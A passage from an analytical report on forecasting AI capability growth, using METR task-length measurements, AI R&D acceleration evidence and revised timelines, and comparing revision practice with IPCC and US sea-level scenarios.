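Governments also need to know when to start preparing. The IPCC's 2021 report gave its sea-level projections as the usual range of heights for each year, and also as a range of years in which the sea might reach a given height. A planner who knows how long a project takes can subtract that time from the projected year to get a start date. The same subtraction works for the 40-hour scenario. The table uses an invented figure of two years for a government to set up and staff a body that can test such systems, and the arrival dates come from the four paths described earlier.

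| Path | 40-hour tasks arrive | Latest start for a two-year preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | 2034 | 2032 |
| Central projection | Late summer 2029 | Late summer 2027 |
| Recent pace | Spring 2028 | Spring 2026 |
| Fast scenario | June 2027 | June 2025 |

In the fast scenario, the latest date to start preparing had passed before the Safety Report came out in February 2026. A team could write, "A government that needs two years to prepare would have to start by late summer 2027 under the central projection, and would already have had to start under the fast scenario." This wording shows readers that waiting is also a decision, without recommending what to do.

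The last item is a *signpost*, a measurement named in advance that shows which path the world is on. A good signpost gives clearly different readings on different paths early on. Starting from tasks of 30 minutes at the end of 2025, task length a year later would be about 1.6 hours on the central projection, 3 hours at the recent pace and nearly 10 hours in the fast scenario. These readings are far enough apart to tell the fast scenario from the central projection six months before the fast scenario reaches 40-hour tasks. That is 18 months too late for a government that needs two years' notice. It would need an earlier signpost, such as evidence that AI is speeding up research inside the companies that build it, which outsiders can see only if the companies publish it.

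## Revising the assessment when the evidence moves

New evidence can make a published scenario look too mild or too extreme. Since February 2026, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown faster than the Safety Report's central projection. US government scientists published an extreme sea-level scenario in 2017 and withdrew it five years later.

### Nine months after the Safety Report

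Bengio and colleagues based their central projection on a doubling time of seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, had already raised the possibility that the trend had sped up since 2024. According to the Safety Report, AI could complete tasks of just over two hours half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a length of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

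At the Safety Report's seven-month doubling time, that length would have grown by a factor of 4.4 over the next fifteen months, to about ten hours in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported lengths of up to 27 hours, 2.7 times the extrapolated figure, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Part of that gap may come from a change in the test. METR's earlier test set had over a hundred software tasks, but few were very long, and from May 2026 METR warned on its web page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The 12-hour figure that the UK government reported for February 2026 matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3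 to 66 hours.

The November update added much longer tasks, so the readings of 2 hours 17 minutes and 27 hours come from different sets of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from August 2025 would have produced 41 hours by November 2026, not 27. Either progress was slower at the start of that period, or the new tasks give lower readings for the same system. Comparing systems that METR has run on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

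The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those estimates, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would raise or lower every task length by a factor of 2.3.

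### The 40-hour scenario, read again

The 40-hour scenario defined earlier uses an 80% success rate, while the 27-hour figure uses 50%. In the figures behind the Safety Report, the 50% length was about four and a half times the 80% length. If that ratio still holds, the 80% length in November 2026 was about six hours. The central projection gives 1.4 hours for that month and the fast scenario gives 7, so the estimate is much closer to the fast scenario.

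At 3.6 months per doubling, six hours grows to 40 hours in September 2027, three months after the fast scenario's date of June 2027 and two years before the central projection's. A 2.3-fold error would move the September date by about four months either way, so June 2027 is within the margin of error.

Measurements of everyday work inside AI companies give much lower estimates than general benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Extrapolating from general benchmark scores, Naam gets an 80% length of 26.7 hours for the best AI in September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes.

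| Starting point | 80% task length, autumn 2026 | Doubling time | 40-hour tasks arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report's central projection | 1.4 hours | 7 months | Late summer 2029 |
| METR's November results, converted | About 6 hours | 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| OpenAI's internal work | About 12 minutes | 3.6 months | Around the start of 2029 |

The last row is generous, because Naam finds that the length of tasks in OpenAI's internal work has been growing much more slowly than in the forecasts.

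METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR warns that they are cleaner than real jobs, and that AI does worse when people judge the whole result. OpenAI's figures also suggest that AI does worse on work inside a company. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. METR measured a similar success rate, 50%, on tasks lasting 27 hours.

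Naam's critics object that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is. They also suggest that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of the other two companies.

Models show the same weakness on METR's newer tasks when the work can't easily be checked. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. A revised assessment therefore has to name the kind of work as well as the task length. Otherwise, two teams could correctly report task lengths of forty hours and twelve minutes in the same month.

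### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The Safety Report says progress could accelerate dramatically if, for example, AI speeds up AI research. Measuring how long a task AI can complete can't show whether this is happening, because bigger computers or better training methods could also let AI complete longer tasks.

METR looked for more direct evidence inside Anthropic. It discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about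 80% of the speed-up, which is a factor of about 1.7 when the doubling is divided on a logarithmic scale.

Google reached a different conclusion about itself in its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), where one heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved, and Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Yet in late November the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that AI's help in building AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

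Both statements can be true, since AI might do a lot of the work while overall progress continues its previous trend, for instance because each improvement takes more effort than the last. The October finding is still better evidence about speed, because it came from an assessment written to answer that question, whereas an executive in an interview has reasons to make the company's methods sound impressive.

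OpenAI is in between. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also cautioned that research as a whole will probably speed up less than its output of code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

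### How far should a surprising report move a forecast?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote "AI 2027", has revised its forecasts publicly throughout 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that is worth more to a company than its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

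The November update was much larger. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human researchers at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's Anthropic report was the biggest reason for the revision. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November was below 4%. The group concluded that its model was wrong but has not yet determined why.

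An unexpected report may also be mistaken. Suppose a forecaster gives the speed-up a 4% chance, and thinks a report like METR's would appear 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that the speed-up is real then rises to 0.032 ÷ (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. If such a report would appear only 1% of the time without a real speed-up, the chance rises to 77%.

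The forecaster's conclusion depends on how easily METR could have been misled, and the redactions hide most of what an outsider would need to judge that. An assessment team could fairly report the METR estimate as limited evidence from a well-placed source. The team would have less reason to adopt the AI Futures Project's new dates as its central projection, because those dates depend heavily on the same redacted material.

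### Does "low-likelihood" still fit?

The 40-hour scenario on tasks like METR's is now close to the measured trend, so a team that still called it unlikely would have to explain why it expected a sudden slowdown.

The answer is less clear for AI that takes over AI research in 2027. Odds of 35–65% are roughly "about as likely as not" in IPCC terms, but they come from one group and are for a somewhat different milestone. Google's findings count against a fast takeover, and the pilot study's 8% and 20% came before any of this evidence. The IPCC's definition covers outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known", and only the "not well known" part would still apply. A heading such as "high-impact outcomes of disputed likelihood" would be more accurate.

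Moving an outcome into the central projection also leaves the report without a fast scenario. The team has to write a new, more extreme one, for example AI completing 40-hour tasks in ordinary company work at the same 80% success rate by the end of 2027. It should leave the old scenario in print with its original date so readers can see that an outcome once presented as extreme became the expected one.

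### The sea-level scenario that shrank

In 2017 US government scientists published six scenarios for sea-level rise by 2100, ranging from 0.3 metres to an "Extreme" of 2.5 metres. They estimated a 0.1% chance of exceeding the Extreme scenario even with very high emissions, but warned that new research on Antarctica might mean the highest outcomes were more likely.

The concern came mainly from a study that Robert DeConto and David Pollard had published the year before. In their model, warm air and water destroy the floating ice shelves that hold back glaciers, which exposes ice cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight. Each collapse exposes another cliff. With high emissions, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100.

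In 2019 Tamsin Edwards and colleagues showed that ice-cliff collapse was not necessary to explain the high sea levels of the distant past, which weakened one of the main arguments for it. The 2022 edition of the US report dropped the 2.5-metre scenario as too implausible for 2100. California removed its 3-metre scenario in 2024, and its highest is now about 2 metres.

Also in 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues simulated Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica with a more detailed account of how cliffs break. Even when they removed its ice shelf completely, the cliffs did not go into runaway collapse this century. The US authors made their decision before this study, and it now has better support. The ice sheet is still at risk, because Thwaites can retreat in other ways and the result may not hold for later centuries.

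The sea could still rise by 2.5 metres, but later than in the dropped scenario. The IPCC's "low confidence" projections for 2150 reach well above that height, and a planner responsible for a railway that will still be running then needs to know this.

Planning for too low an extreme can do more harm than planning for too high a one, which is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before withdrawing an extreme than before adding one. If a town builds its sea wall for 2.5 metres and needs only 2, it has spent too much, but the wall still works. If it builds for 1 metre, it may have to start again. But keeping an outdated extreme also does harm. If the town bans housing on all land below the 2.5-metre line, it gives up homes that a 2-metre line would allow. Residents who discover that scientists abandoned the figure years ago may also distrust the next one.

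### How each body updates its reports

The IPCC published its physical science reports in 2013 and 2021, eight years apart. Special reports fill some of the gap. The 2019 ocean report, for example, lowered the IPCC's confidence in its judgement on the Atlantic circulation two years before the full assessment did. In November 2025 the IPCC held a workshop on high-impact events and tipping points, and the workshop report came out in July 2026.

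| Body | Full reports | Between full reports | Who has to agree to an interim text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 2013 and 2021, with the next in draft | Special reports and workshops | Governments, for a special report's summary; no government approves a workshop report |
| AI Safety Report | January 2025 and February 2026 | Two short "key updates" in autumn 2025 | The writing team |
| UN panel | Every year from 2026 | Thematic briefs | The panel's members |

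The workshop can change what authors write next, but the wording governments approved in 2021 stands until they approve the new summary. Reviewers are now commenting on a draft of the Seventh Assessment, whose physical science volume has a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and tipping points.

A slow cycle does less damage in climate science than it would in AI. At the recent rate of almost 4 millimetres a year, the sea rises by about 3 centimetres in eight years. The main thing that goes out of date is scientists' understanding of what the ice might do. AI assessments have to keep up with changes in the technology as well. The Safety Report's evidence stops in December 2025, so its figures will be 14 months old if the next edition comes out in February 2027. Over those 14 months, task length would grow fourfold if it doubled every seven months, and about fifteenfold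 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

A yearly report therefore can't keep a task-length figure current. The key updates are better suited to this because the writers can publish them as soon as they agree. Bengio and colleagues used the first, in October 2025, to report new capabilities, and the second, a month later, to cover safeguards. The UN panel's thematic briefs could serve the same purpose, though its 40 members, who come from many countries, may take longer to agree than a single writing team.

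A key update is faster than a full report but gets less review, and a minister who has read the February edition may never see the update. The simplest partial remedy is to print the evidence cutoff and the doubling time beside the number, so that readers can work out how outdated it is.

### What frequent revision costs

METR changes its figures more often than any of these bodies and lists the changes by date on its web page. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's task length at about 14.5 hours. On 3 March it logged a calculation error and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR published the correction within two weeks, but anyone who had copied the first figure into a briefing had no notice that it was wrong.

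Forecasters can also revise too eagerly. In January Cotra gave a median forecast that the best AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, after the 12-hour reading, Cotra thought the forecast "much too conservative". The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the original median. METR had changed its tasks, so the later result doesn't prove the January forecast right. But a team that had doubled its central projection in March because of one noisy reading would probably have had to lower it again.

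Readers may also expect one revision to be followed by another in the same direction. The psychologists Sigrid Møyner Hohle and Karl Halvor Teigen reported in 2015 that people did this when experts raised or lowered their probability for an event. That is a mistake if the experts have already used all the evidence they have, since new evidence could point either way. A reader who sees the US extreme fall from 2.5 to 2.0 metres may therefore wait for 1.5 before building anything. A minister who sees AI forecasts get shorter every quarter may prepare for a date earlier than any forecaster believes.

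There is little direct evidence on whether revisions reduce trust. Howe and colleagues' experiment on sea-level forecasts did not show people a forecast that changed. Readers could take the AI Futures Project's changes during 2026 as honesty or as evidence that nobody knows what will happen. The group makes it easier to see the changes as honest by publishing its reasons for each one and grading its old predictions, including those that came out badly.

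A team can limit these problems by deciding in advance which parts of a report will change often. It can keep the threshold and the meaning of the probability words fixed for a whole cycle and update the measurements as new ones come in. The Thames planners similarly fix the height of the walls and let the deadlines move. If the method behind a measurement has to change, as METR's did, the team can report results for one or two older systems under both versions, much as statisticians link an old price index to a new one.

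The team can also ask whether a change would affect anyone's decision. In the invented example of the £1 billion preparations, the government should prepare if the chance of a fast future is above 12.5%. Raising the estimate from 15% to 20% would not affect that choice, so the revision could wait for the next yearly report. An equal drop, from 15% to 10%, would reverse the choice and justify an immediate update.
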